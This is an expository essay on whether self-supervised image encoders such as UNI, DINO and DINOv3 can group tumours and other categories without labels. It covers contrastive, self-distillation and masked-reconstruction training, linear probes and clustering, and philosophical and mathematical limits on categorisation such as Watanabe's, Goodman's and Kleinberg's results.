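# Whether learning systems can distinguish categories such as tumours without being taught them

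## The question and the background it needs

Most machine learning systems that sort medical images learn from examples that experts have labelled. Others learn from the images alone, with no diagnoses, outlines or category names. These systems still learn to represent some images as alike and others as different, and the resulting groups often resemble categories that pathologists use, including tumours. Experiments can only partly settle whether such a system can distinguish tumours, and in what sense it does so without being taught. The answer also depends on what "distinguish" and "taught" mean.

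Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology*, trained a network called UNI on about 100 million small patches of microscope images from 100,426 slides of 20 major tissue types. They gave it no labels (category names or outlines that a person attaches to training images). They then tested it on CRC-100K, a public collection of colorectal tissue patches in nine classes, one of which is tumour. For each of 7,180 test patches, they found which of 100,000 other patches UNI represented most similarly, and used the class names only to check whether the two matched. The two patches belonged to the same class in 91.3% of cases.

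That figure is an average over all nine classes, so it does not give the rate for tumour alone, but it makes it likely that most tumour patches lie near other tumour patches. The test is also fairly easy. A network trained only on everyday photographs scored 70.4% on it, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the tissue types in this collection look very different from one another. On a harder task with 32 types of cancer, a simple classifier using UNI's output averaged 65.7% across the types.

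Something in UNI separates tumour patches from most others. It could be responding to tumour as a doctor understands the word, to crowded dark nuclei, or to some texture that tumours happen to have in this collection. The 91.3% is consistent with any of these.

### Training with labels and without them

An ordinary diagnostic system is given its categories and learns, by correction, which image features go with them. In *Primary liver cancer classification from routine tumour biopsy* (2024), people outlined the tumour areas on each slide by hand and cut the slides into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, so that every tile carried the label "tumour" or "non-tumour". In this kind of training, the network takes in a tile and outputs a number that estimates how likely the tile is to show tumour. The training procedure compares that number with the label, calculates how much each of the network's adjustable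 weights contributed to the gap, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough tiles, the network usually gives good answers for tiles outside the training set.

*Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* lists the cost and time of expert labelling among the major bottlenecks in the field. Labels of this kind also depend on judgement. Flannery, DeSilvio and colleagues (2025) note in *Information-driven Fusion of Pathology Foundation Models for Enhanced Disease Characterization* that pathologists reading the same slide can disagree, particularly over borderline lesions.

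Self-supervised learning is a kind of unsupervised learning, or learning without labels, in which the training task is made from the images themselves. UNI's training method, DINOv2, produces two altered views of each patch and passes them through two copies of the network. It then adjusts the first copy so that its output for one view matches the second copy's output for the other. The method also hides parts of a patch and trains the first copy to predict, from what remains, the second copy's output for the hidden parts. Neither task uses information about which patches contain tumours.

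Builders of anomaly-based systems typically train a network only on images of healthy tissue or organs, for instance by making it compress and rebuild each image. If the network rebuilds a new image badly, that image gets a high anomaly score, which measures how far it departs from what the network learned as normal. A tumour should score high, but so might a scar or a scan from an unfamiliar machine. This method doesn't require anyone to label tumours, but someone still has to decide which training images are healthy.

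### Encoders, embeddings and how to test them

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's embedding. Virchow2, one of the encoders that Flannery and colleagues compared, turns a patch of 224 by 224 pixels into 2,560 numbers. Treating these numbers as coordinates makes each patch a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and two patches count as more similar the closer their points are. Chen and colleagues found the most similar patch by looking up the nearest point.

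A linear probe tests which classes the embeddings separate. The researcher freezes the encoder's weights and trains a very simple classifier on its labelled embeddings. For two classes, the classifier multiplies each number *x*ᵢ in the embedding by a weight *w*ᵢ, adds the products and a constant *b*, and chooses a class according to whether the total, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*, is above or below zero. This divides the embedding space with one flat boundary. *Separability of histopathology foundation model embeddings of stimulated Raman histology images* describes such a probe, a logistic regression that sorts subtypes of lung carcinoma using embeddings from eleven frozen pathology encoders.

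A cluster is a set of embeddings that an algorithm groups without any labels. The most common algorithm, k-means, places *k* centres among the embeddings, where *k* is a number the researcher picks. It assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats both steps until little changes. In *Domain-specific optimization and diverse evaluation of self-supervised models for histopathology* (2023), k-means sorted 60 million tissue patches into 18,000 clusters.

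A foundation model is a large encoder trained once on broad data and then reused by others for many tasks. *Decoding pathology* counts UNI as one, but Chen and colleagues, who built UNI, wrote that it needed further development before it could serve every use in anatomic pathology.

The Dice score measures how well two regions overlap. For regions *A* and *B* it is 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|), twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. If a system and a radiologist each mark 100 pixels as tumour, and 80 of those pixels are the same, the score is 0.8.

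### What a tumour is and how it looks

A tumour is an abnormal mass of tissue that forms when cells divide more than they should or fail to die when they should. A benign tumour stays where it is, while a malignant one, a cancer, invades surrounding tissue and can spread to other parts of the body. These definitions describe how cells behave over time, but an image shows them at one moment, so anyone diagnosing from an image infers behaviour from appearance.

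Laboratories usually stain thin slices of tissue with two dyes before examining them under a microscope. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. In healthy glandular tissue, the cells form regular rings and have small, evenly spaced nuclei. In a cancer of such tissue, the glands tend to lose their shape and the nuclei become larger, darker and more crowded. *A Contrastive Learning Framework for Label-Efficient Gastric Cancer Detection* (2026) presents heat maps of the areas that most influenced a classifier's decisions about stomach tissue. In all three sample patches, the maps highlighted irregular glands and densely packed nuclei. However, the classifier had received tumour labels in its last stage of training, so the maps cannot show what the network would have picked out without those labels.

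Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows organs inside the living body, at a scale far too coarse for single cells. The scanner can weight the signal in different ways, and for the brain three are standard:

- On a T1-weighted image fluid is dark, and many tumours look as dark as the tissue around them or darker, unless an injected contrast agent brightens them.
- On a T2-weighted image fluid is bright, and so are most tumours, which tend to hold more water than healthy tissue.
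- FLAIR is a T2-weighted image that suppresses the signal from free fluid, so that a tumour and the swelling around it stay bright while the brain's fluid-filled cavities go dark.

Tumours in the same organ can look different on MRI. In *Tumor-aware augmentation with task-guided attention analysis improves rectal cancer segmentation* (2026), k-means divided rectal tumours into a bright, well-defined group and a dark group that is hard to make out. The division was stable across 1,000 resamplings of the training patients, where the median agreement with the original grouping was 96%. But the procedure compared tumour with background, so it needed the location of each tumour beforehand.

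### Object constitution

If tumours look so different from one another, something has to make them count as instances of one kind. Philosophers use the term "object constitution" for the process by which varying appearances come to count as appearances of one thing or kind. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who argued in the eighteenth century that the mind must unite many impressions under a concept to experience an object. Edmund Husserl developed it in the twentieth century by describing in detail how we perceive one thing as the sides we see change.

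*The Origin of Patterns* (Duin, 2021) asks whether the patterns studied in pattern recognition lie in the world or come from the observer. Duin argues that they come from the observer, and illustrates this with 75 slides of colon tissue: 25 normal, 25 with adenoma (a benign growth that can turn into cancer) and 25 with cancer. He took 100 small areas from each slide, described each by 29 hand-designed features and ran k-means clustering on all 7,500. The clusters bore almost no relation to the three diagnoses.

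UNI's result is hard to compare directly with Duin's, because the two tests differ in more than the network. Duin gave every area the diagnosis of its whole slide, although much of the tissue on a cancer slide can look normal, and he did not try to find the best features. His experiment shows that some descriptions of an image do not produce a grouping by diagnosis, which is a narrower claim than his thesis.

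### Four things that "distinguish" can mean

People who say a system distinguishes tumours may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

The least demanding is separability, which means that the embeddings contain enough information for a labelled probe to tell tumour from other tissue. On CRC-100K, a linear probe on UNI's embeddings averaged 87.4% correct across the nine classes. UNI was trained without labels, but the probe, which placed the boundaries between classes, was trained on 100,000 labelled patches. In a space of many dimensions, a flat boundary may separate two groups even when they lie close together overall. Flannery and colleagues measured how far apart tumour and benign tiles lay using the silhouette coefficient, which compares each tile's distance from its own group with its distance from the other and runs from −1 to +1. Four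 of the five encoders scored below 0.4. A combination of features from all five scored 0.48, but labels had helped to select those features. The measurements also come from a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, which distorts distances, so they are a rough guide at best.

Clustering is a stricter test, because the algorithm receives no labels and has to form the groups itself. In *ORCA* (2025), a self-supervised network processed 2.1 million patches of pancreatic tissue, and a pathologist then named each of 30 clusters by describing what the 20 patches nearest its centre showed. In *STARC-9* (2025), people likewise reviewed each cluster of colorectal tissue before any of them counted as "TUM", for tumour. Clusters also need not match the categories a pathologist would use. When k-means divided UNI embeddings into five clusters in *Predicting Metastatic Risk from Primary Cancer Tissue Architecture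 via Distance-Aware Spatial Modeling* (2026), a pathologist found high-grade cancer in one, but benign and cancerous gland tissue together in another. The strongest grouping may not even be medical. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) shows that the embeddings of several pathology encoders group somewhat by type of cancer but, in general, more by the hospital that supplied the slide.

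Both of these concern whole patches, but someone planning an operation wants to know where the tumour ends. That requires individuation, which means marking off one thing from its surroundings. A system could trace a mass on a brain scan with a Dice score of 0.9 and still be unable to classify it as a tumour, a cyst or an abscess. UNI can classify patches without outlining anything in them. To get outlines from it, Chen and colleagues trained it further on reference outlines for eight types of cell, and it then reached an average Dice score of 0.721.

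A pathologist who recognises something as a tumour places it in a category that has further implications, such as that it may grow or spread, or that the patient may need surgery. She can also be wrong, and can usually say what would show it. Duin recounts an experiment in which people had two seconds to diagnose each of ten images of colon tissue. Second-year medical students averaged 39%, while trainees and experienced pathologists both reached about 86%. The trainees searched the image and then decided, whereas the pathologists seemed to recognise the condition at once and then search for confirmation. Even among people, equal accuracy can come from different processes, which is a reason for caution in inferring from a network's score that it recognises tumours.

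For now, "untaught" means that nobody gave the system category labels during training, such as which images show a tumour. UNI is untaught in this sense, though a linear probe on top of it is not. The liver system falls in between, because its network learned from tumour outlines, but a clustering algorithm then grouped the tumour tiles without being given the names of the cancers. This definition leaves open whether people also teach a system in less visible ways, such as by choosing which changes to an image it must learn to ignore.

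## How groups form in a system that is given no categories

In most self-supervised methods, groups form among a network's embeddings as a by-product of the training task, without the network being trained to sort images into groups. Most current encoders use contrastive learning, self-distillation, masked reconstruction or a mixture of these. In each method, one mechanism draws the embeddings of certain images together, and another prevents collapse, in which the network gives every image the same embedding.

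### The cat neuron

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, without labels saying what the frames showed. This early work drew wide attention after it was presented at a 2012 conference. The researchers trained the network's billion adjustable weights for three days on 1,000 machines, so that it could rebuild each frame from its own internal signals. A further term in the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) encouraged similar features to pool together, so that small shifts in a picture changed the signals less.

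After training, the researchers looked for single units, or neurons, that responded to particular things. The network had learned without labels, but they needed labelled test images to find the neuron that best detected cat faces. They ran each neuron on the images, tried 20 cut-off values for its output, and kept the neuron with the best score. It was right 74.8% of the time. Answering "no cat" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best neuron in the same network before training scored 66.0%. The same search found both neurons, so the difference of about nine points is a fair measure of what training added.

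In the test on faces, the best neuron scored 81.7%. Le and colleagues then removed every training frame in which a separate program detected a face, and retrained the network. The best score fell to 72.5%, slightly below the 74.0% of the best simple filter. The network's advantage on faces depended on having faces in its training frames, even though none were labelled as faces.

### Contrastive learning

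Contrastive learning drops the rebuilding and compares images directly. The method makes two altered views of one image, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and treats them as a positive pair. Views of other images serve as negatives. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives the most widely used loss, InfoNCE, in this form:

*L*(*f*) = −E[ log ( exp(*s*(*U*, *V*₀)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(*s*(*U*, *V*ᵢ)/τ) ) ], where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *K*

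- *f* is the encoder, and *L*(*f*) is the loss that training reduces by adjusting it.
- *U* is the embedding of one view of an image, and *V*₀ is the embedding of another view of the same image.
- *V*₁ to *V*_K are the embeddings of *K* negatives, drawn at random.
- *s* is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.
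- τ, the temperature, is a small positive number. The smaller it is, the more a given difference in similarity counts.
- E means the average over the training data.

The fraction inside the logarithm lies between 0 and 1 and works as the probability that the network assigns to the right partner. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced the loss, describes it as the ordinary classification loss for picking the positive out of the set. The correct answer is always the other view of the same image.

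Suppose there is one negative, τ is 0.1, the positive has similarity 0.8 and the negative 0.6. The fraction is *e*⁸/(*e*⁸ + *e*⁶), or about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. If training lowers the negative's similarity to 0.2, the fraction rises to 0.998 and the loss falls to nearly zero. Raising the positive's similarity would also reduce the loss. So the numerator pulls the two views of an image together, and the denominator pushes different images apart. With many negatives, the push on each is proportional to its share of the sum, so the negatives most similar to the image are pushed hardest. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) identifies this push as what prevents collapse in contrastive methods.

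This makes the grouping of tumours puzzling. Two tumour patches from different patients count as negatives, and the loss pushes them apart especially hard because they look alike. Yet they may end up as neighbours. Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026), in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, point to a theory that explains this by overlap between views. A tight crop of one tumour, with its colours changed, may look almost the same as a tight crop of another. The encoder has to place each crop near the other views of its own image, but it can't easily distinguish the two crops, so the two images come closer together. Nothing counters the push between images that share no such similar views. The effect also depends on the network's inductive bias, since a network flexible enough to memorise every image could keep them all apart.

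### An example with four patches

The choice of alterations can change the grouping completely. Suppose an encoder describes a tissue patch by two numbers, one for the type of tissue and one for the strength of the stain, and receives four patches:

- tumour, dark stain: (1, 3)
- tumour, pale stain: (1, 0)
- normal, dark stain: (0, 3)
- normal, pale stain: (0, 0)

The two dark patches lie 1 apart, as do the two pale ones, while the two tumour patches lie 3 apart. Each patch's nearest neighbour is therefore the one with the same stain. K-means looks for the division with the smallest total squared distance between the patches and the centres of their clusters. That total is 1 for a division by stain and 9 for a division by tissue, so the best division into two clusters separates the dark patches from the pale ones.

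Now suppose that training includes random changes of colour. The encoder receives a dark and a pale version of the same piece of tissue, and the loss falls when their embeddings agree. The encoder can achieve this by giving the stain less weight. If training shrinks the stain axis to a tenth, the patches move to (1, 0.3), (1, 0), (0, 0.3) and (0, 0). The two tumour patches are now 0.3 apart, while the two dark patches are still 1 apart. The total for a division by tissue has dropped to 0.09, while the total for a division by stain is still 1, so the best division is now tumour against normal.

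Shrinking the stain axis to any size below a third of the original would have had the same effect. The network received no tumour labels, but someone did decide that it should ignore colour. If the alterations had blurred the nuclei and left the colour alone, the tissue axis would have shrunk and the patches would have grouped more tightly by stain. Real patches are less tidy than these four. Dark nuclei are one sign of cancer, so a network that discards too much colour information may lose some of what distinguishes a tumour.

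### Self-distillation

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced DINO, which needs no negatives. It is the ancestor of DINOv2, the method behind the pathology encoder UNI. DINO uses two networks with the same design, a student and a teacher. Each turns a view into *K* numbers and then into *K* probabilities that add up to 1. The *K* outputs have no names, and nobody assigns them a meaning. The student's loss for a pair of views is

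*H*(*P*ₜ, *P*ₛ) = −Σₖ *P*ₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ log *P*ₛ⁽ᵏ⁾

where *P*ₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the probability that the teacher gives to output *k* for one view and *P*ₛ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the student's probability for the same output on another view. For a given teacher output, the loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree.

The teacher's views are all large crops, which typically cover more than half the image, while the student also receives small ones. The student must therefore give a small crop showing a dog's ear the same output as the teacher gives a large crop showing most of the dog. Training can also group different images, because they all share the same *K* outputs and similar images tend to fit the same ones. When Caron and colleagues left out the small crops, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 67.9% on a nearest-neighbour test using ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

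The teacher has no training of its own. After each step, its weights θₜ move slightly towards the student's weights θₛ:

θₜ ← λθₜ + (1 − λ)θₛ

Here λ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1, so the teacher at first moves 0.4% of the way toward the student at each step and is in effect a running average of past students. In Caron and colleagues' experiments, the teacher performed better than the student throughout training, which may be why its outputs make useful targets. When the teacher was just a copy of the current student, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes.

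Without negatives, the networks could satisfy the loss by giving the same output for every image. Two operations on the teacher prevent this:

- Centring subtracts a running average from each of the teacher's *K* outputs. If output 7 is high for every image, the average for output 7 is high as well, and the subtraction removes the advantage. By itself, though, centring favours a collapse in which all *K* outputs are equally likely.
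- Sharpening uses a low temperature to concentrate the teacher's probabilities on a few outputs. By itself it favours a collapse onto a single output.

Each operation counters the collapse that the other encourages, and training collapsed when Caron and colleagues removed either one. Together they make the teacher strongly favour particular outputs for each image while using many outputs across all the images. This replaces the step in contrastive learning that directly pushes different images apart.

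Caron and colleagues trained DINO on ImageNet without its labels. Their best encoder scored 80.1% on a linear probe. Among small networks of the same design, DINO scored 77.0%, against 79.8% for a network trained with labels. They also made masks from the areas that the last layer drew on most heavily, and compared these with human outlines of objects. The overlap was 45.9% of the combined area for DINO and 27.3% for the network trained with labels, although an untrained network already reached 22.0%. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a re-examination of DINO, counts the discovery of such properties among DINO's important contributions.

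### Masked reconstruction

In the third method the training signal comes from a single image. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, cut each image into small squares and hid about 75% of them at random. The encoder processed only the squares that remained. A second, smaller network, the decoder, then used the encoder's output to rebuild the missing pixels. The loss is the average squared difference between the rebuilt pixels and the hidden ones:

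*L* = (1/|*M*|) Σᵢ ‖*x̂*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ‖², where the sum runs over the hidden squares *M*

Here *x*ᵢ is the true pixels of a hidden square and *x̂*ᵢ the rebuilt ones. Hiding so much of the image matters because, if only a few squares were missing, the network could fill the gaps by copying colours from neighbouring squares.

This loss does not compare images with each other. Two images get similar embeddings only if the same information helps to rebuild both, and their embeddings move apart when the decoder needs different information for each. Two patches of glandular tissue, for example, may get similar embeddings because knowing that there is a ring of cells helps to complete either picture. Collapse is not a danger in the same way, since a decoder given the same embedding for every image could only produce the same picture every time, and the loss would stay high.

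Masked reconstruction would probably still group the four patches by stain. The decoder can't rebuild dark pixels correctly unless the encoder's output records how dark the stain is, so minimising the loss doesn't push the encoder to shrink that axis. This may help explain why the method works best when followed by further training. The largest standard network trained by He and colleagues reached 87.8% on ImageNet, but only after training on the labels.

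Many newer methods predict embeddings instead of pixels. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *DINOv3* that this gives more powerful, higher-level features. DINOv2 and DINOv3 combine this approach with self-distillation, so the exact shade of a hidden square matters only as far as it affects the teacher network's output.

### Objects that appear together

All of this assumes that two views of one image show the same thing. Aubret and colleagues tested this by using a separate network, trained on labels, to classify each crop in a million pairs of random crops from ImageNet. They estimated that the two crops showed different things about 15% of the time under standard settings. One crop might show a mug and the other the food beside it, and the loss would still make their representations more similar.

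*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* shows that, at the optimum of the InfoNCE loss, the score of a pair estimates the ratio *p*(*x*|*c*)/*p*(*x*), where *x* is one view and *c* is the context from which the network must identify it. The ratio measures how much more often *x* appears with *c* than it does in general. If forks and plates often appear in the same photograph, a fork and a plate should get a high score even though they look nothing alike.

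To look for this effect, Aubret and colleagues cut single objects out of photographs and removed the background, so that a network could not link a fork to a plate by the table under it. They then counted how often pairs of categories occurred together in separate collections of everyday scenes. Finally, they checked whether the categories that occurred together most often also had the most similar embeddings. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 0 for no relation and 1 for identical rankings.

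They compared the encoder, which they call the backbone, with the projection head, a small network on top of it that computes the outputs used in the loss. After training, researchers normally discard the head and keep the encoder. For DINO, with co-occurrences from the COCO collection, tau was 0.09 in the encoder and 0.334 in the best layer of the head. The encoder was better at telling categories apart. Given one example image of each category, it matched a new image to the right one 92.9% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the last layer of the head. The encoder mainly holds information about what kind of thing an object is, and the head holds more about what the object appears with.

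The difference between the encoder and the head is one of degree. With two other collections of scenes, tau for DINO rose only from 0.193 in the encoder to 0.224 in the head, and from 0.398 to 0.433, so the encoder also captures a good deal of co-occurrence. There were a few exceptions among the other methods. Aubret and colleagues also report that similarities between categories in the head match people's judgements more closely than those in the encoder. For BYOL, an earlier self-distillation method, the correlation rose from 0.183 to 0.227, but for DINO it rose only from 0.305 to 0.311.

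Networks that captured more co-occurrence also tended to classify ImageNet better, with a correlation of 0.78 when the co-occurrences came from COCO. Better networks might capture more of everything, so Aubret and colleagues ran an experiment that controlled the co-occurrences. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into contexts, so boats could be grouped with elephants. During training, with probability *p*, they replaced the second view in a pair with an image of a different class from the same context. They trained networks this way with DINO and SimCLR, a contrastive method, for 100 passes through the data.

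With 300 contexts of three or four classes each, accuracy rose by up to 5.52 percentage points at *p* = 0.3. It fell at higher values of *p*, and DINO collapsed at 0.7 and 0.9. Smaller contexts worked better than larger ones. Pairing boats with elephants probably helps a network to recognise boats because all boats then have the same partners, so pulling each boat towards elephants also pulls the boats towards one another.

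But Aubret and colleagues had to know the class of every image to build the pairs, and the pairing passed some of that knowledge into training, so part of the gain may come indirectly from labels. In ordinary photographs, classes are less closely linked, because a fork may lie beside a plate, a laptop or nothing at all. The experiment shows that regular co-occurrence can help categories to form, but the size of the effect in normal training remains uncertain.

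The study used everyday objects, not medical images. If its result carries over to tissue, training on crops would lead a system to represent tumour cells and the fibrous tissue around them as somewhat more similar, because many patches contain both. Pathologists need to distinguish the two.

### DINOv3 and its successors

DINOv3 applies these ideas on a much larger scale. Siméoni and colleagues trained a network of 6.7 billion weights for a million steps, mainly on 1.7 billion web images that an automatic procedure had selected from about 17 billion. The loss for this stage was

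*L* = *L*_DINO + *L*_iBOT + 0.1 × *L*_Koleo

The first term trains the model by self-distillation on whole images, and the second trains it to predict the teacher's output for hidden squares. The third spreads the embeddings in each batch evenly through the space, which again pushes the embeddings of different images apart directly.

Long training had a side effect. Accuracy on whole images kept rising, but after about 200,000 steps the network became worse at assigning the parts of an image to the right objects. More and more unrelated squares had similar embeddings. Siméoni and colleagues corrected this with a further stage of training that added a term called Gram anchoring:

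*L*_Gram = ‖*X*ₛ*X*ₛᵀ − *X*_G*X*_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of *X*ₛ is the student's embedding of one square, scaled to length 1, and *X*_G holds the embeddings of the same squares from an earlier version of the network. Multiplying each matrix by its transpose gives the similarities between all pairs of squares. The embeddings can therefore change, as long as the similarities within the image stay close to the earlier ones. Evidently a network can get better at grouping whole images while it gets worse at grouping the parts of one image.

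On ImageNet, a linear probe on DINOv3 scored 88.4%, compared with 87.3% for DINOv2 and 85.9% for Web-DINO, another large self-supervised encoder. Two leading encoders trained on images with captions, SigLIP 2 and PEcore, scored 89.1% and 89.3%. Training without text now works nearly as well as training with it on this test, which leaves little room for further gains. DINOv3's improvement over DINOv2 is clearer on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, where accuracy rose from 66.4% to 79.0%. The ImageNet scores may also overstate the abilities of DINOv2 and DINOv3. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that DINOv2's training data included web images chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's, and that DINOv3 was trained partly on ImageNet itself, without the labels.

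Several papers refine or build on this work. *CODI* (2026) changes how networks distil from one another, *Growing to See* (2026) aims to make training more efficient, and *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) investigates where grouping by meaning arises in DINO-style training. All three use labelled examples to evaluate their encoders on ImageNet. *CanViT* (2026) supplied linear probes for the five smaller DINOv3 transformers, which had been released without them. These probes matched or exceeded the best accuracy that Siméoni and colleagues had reported for each transformer on a relabelled version of ImageNet.

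### Probes compared with clustering

The linear probe on DINOv3 learned from the labels of about 1.28 million photographs, so, as with UNI, a high score does not mean that the encoder sorted the images by itself. The nearest-neighbour test uses the same labels. *Growing to See* assigns each new image a class based on the labels of the most similar training images, giving closer images more weight. This test trains no boundary, so it depends more directly on which images lie close together, but it still needs labelled examples of every class.

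Clustering comes closer to learning categories without being taught them. In *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, Baydar and Akbas (2025) introduced ICCE, a method that uses embeddings from a frozen DINOv2 model. For each image, they collected the neighbours within a fixed distance, adding more if there were too few. They trained 50 small classifiers to give an image and its neighbours the same output, merged the resulting groupings into one, and trained a final classifier on the merged groups. ICCE reached 70.4% accuracy on ImageNet, which they believe is the first result above 70% without any labels in training.

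| Encoder | Test on ImageNet | Use of labels after the encoder's training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, small network | Linear probe | To place the boundaries | 79.7% |
| DINO, small network | Nearest neighbours | To vote on each image | 78.3% |
| DINOv2 | Linear probe | To place the boundaries | 87.3% |
| DINOv3 | Linear probe | To place the boundaries | 88.4% |
| DINOv2 with ICCE | Clustering | Only to score the result | 70.4% |

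Even the clustering score requires labels after the clusters have formed, because clusters have no names. *I-Con* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which pairs clusters with classes one-to-one to give the highest accuracy. If cluster 412 contains mostly spaniels, it will probably count as the spaniel cluster, and every other dog in it will count as a mistake. A score of 70.4% means that about seven images in ten fell into the cluster matched with their own class.

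The 17-point gap between DINOv2's two scores is only a rough measure of what the labels add. The probe result comes from a larger version of DINOv2 than the one Baydar and Akbas name in their tests of ICCE's components. Even when they chose neighbours by their true classes, clustering with the loss they started from was still less accurate than a linear probe on the same embeddings. The clustering method therefore accounts for some of the gap, and the embeddings may separate the classes better than the clusters do.

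Baydar and Akbas also told their method how many classes to look for, as is common in this research. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but a collection of tissue patches has no agreed number, and changing the number can make the method merge tumour with normal tissue or split tumour into several groups. *INSID3* (2026), which uses DINOv3 embeddings to group the squares of single images, does not fix the number of groups in advance. It starts from small regions and repeatedly merges similar neighbours, but a person still has to set the threshold that determines how coarse the final groups are.

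## Why unlabelled data alone do not fix the categories

The clustering methods just described, ICCE and INSID3, both need a person to choose a number of groups or a threshold. Better algorithms would still need choices like these, because the same images can be grouped in many ways. Proofs of this exist for the similarity between objects, for clustering, and for the hidden factors behind images. How far each proof applies to tumours depends on its assumptions.

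### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe derived the ugly duckling theorem, named after Hans Christian Andersen's story, in 1969. It implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, if similarity is measured by the number of classes two objects share and any set of objects counts as a class.

Given *n* distinct objects, there are 2ⁿ possible classes, because each object is either in a class or out of it. Any two objects appear together in 2ⁿ⁻² of these classes, because each of the other *n* − 2 objects can be in or out.

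The four patches in the staining example give 16 possible classes. The two tumour patches appear together in four of them: the pair alone, the pair with either one of the normal patches, and all four patches. The two darkly stained patches also appear together in four. By this count, a dark tumour patch is as similar to a dark normal patch as to a pale tumour patch.

Describing the patches by features doesn't fix the categories. If "tumour" and "dark" count as features, then so do their logical combinations, such as "tumour or dark, but not both". Two yes-or-no features have 16 such combinations, and any two patches that differ in one or both features have the same value for exactly eight of them.

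The tie in Watanabe's theorem, where any two different objects are equally similar, depends on giving every class the same weight, which nobody does in practice. A pathologist cares about the class "tumour" but not the class "dark tumour or pale normal tissue". *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) breaks the tie by giving more weight to classes that a shorter computer program can generate. This favours simple classes, but the length of a program depends on the programming language, so the choice of language also affects which classes are favoured. The psychologists Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner pointed out in 1993 that a barber's pole would be more similar to a zebra than a horse is if stripes were given enough weight. Watanabe's theorem shows that similarity requires some weighting of this kind, but not that all weightings are equally good.

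### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a related problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the first implies that the remaining emeralds are green and the second implies that they are blue.

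Whether a word needs a date in its definition depends on which words one starts with. Goodman used this point to answer the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" because we have long used it to make predictions, which he called entrenchment.

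We can construct the same problem for tumours. Call a patch "tumal" if it comes from a hospital that supplied training slides and shows a tumour, or if it comes from any other hospital and shows normal tissue. In the training slides, the tumal patches are exactly the tumour patches. A system that had learned "tumal" instead of "tumour" would classify patches from those hospitals correctly, but would mistake tumours for normal tissue and normal tissue for tumours in slides from any other hospital.

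Labels would not rule this out, because a pathologist who labelled every training patch would give the same answers for both categories. So Goodman's argument applies to supervised learning too. Any learner needs some inductive bias to generalise from its training cases to new ones. Without labels, even the grouping of the training patches is also unspecified.

### Kleinberg's theorem on clustering

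Watanabe's theorem leaves out distance, which an encoder does provide. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that distances are not enough either, if we want the rule that turns distances into groups to have three properties:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the groups.
- **Richness:** for every possible way of dividing the objects into groups, there are some distances for which the rule produces it.
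- **Consistency:** if distances within groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between groups grow or stay the same, the groups do not change.

No rule has all three when there are at least two objects. Suppose one did. By richness, the rule puts every object in its own group for some distances, *d*₁, and puts all the objects in one group for others, *d*₂. If we multiply *d*₂ by a large enough number, every distance will exceed the corresponding one in *d*₁. For example, if the largest distance in *d*₁ is 3 and the smallest in *d*₂ is 0.1, multiplying by 40 is enough. By scale invariance, the objects still form one group. But we can also get these distances by starting from *d*₁, where every object is in its own group, and increasing all the distances between groups. By consistency, every object must then still be in its own group, which is a contradiction.

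Practical methods get by with two of the properties. Single linkage, for instance, starts with every object on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other. Someone has to decide when it stops, and each of the usual stopping rules gives up a different property:

| When merging stops | Property it lacks |
|---|---|
| When *k* groups remain | Richness, since the rule never produces any other number of groups |
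| When the nearest groups are more than a fixed distance apart | Scale invariance, since changing the units changes the groups |
| When the nearest groups are more than a fixed fraction of the largest distance apart | Consistency, since moving groups further apart raises the limit and can cause new merges |

Baydar and Akbas made the first kind of choice when they set the number of classes for ICCE to find. The threshold in INSID3 resembles the second kind.

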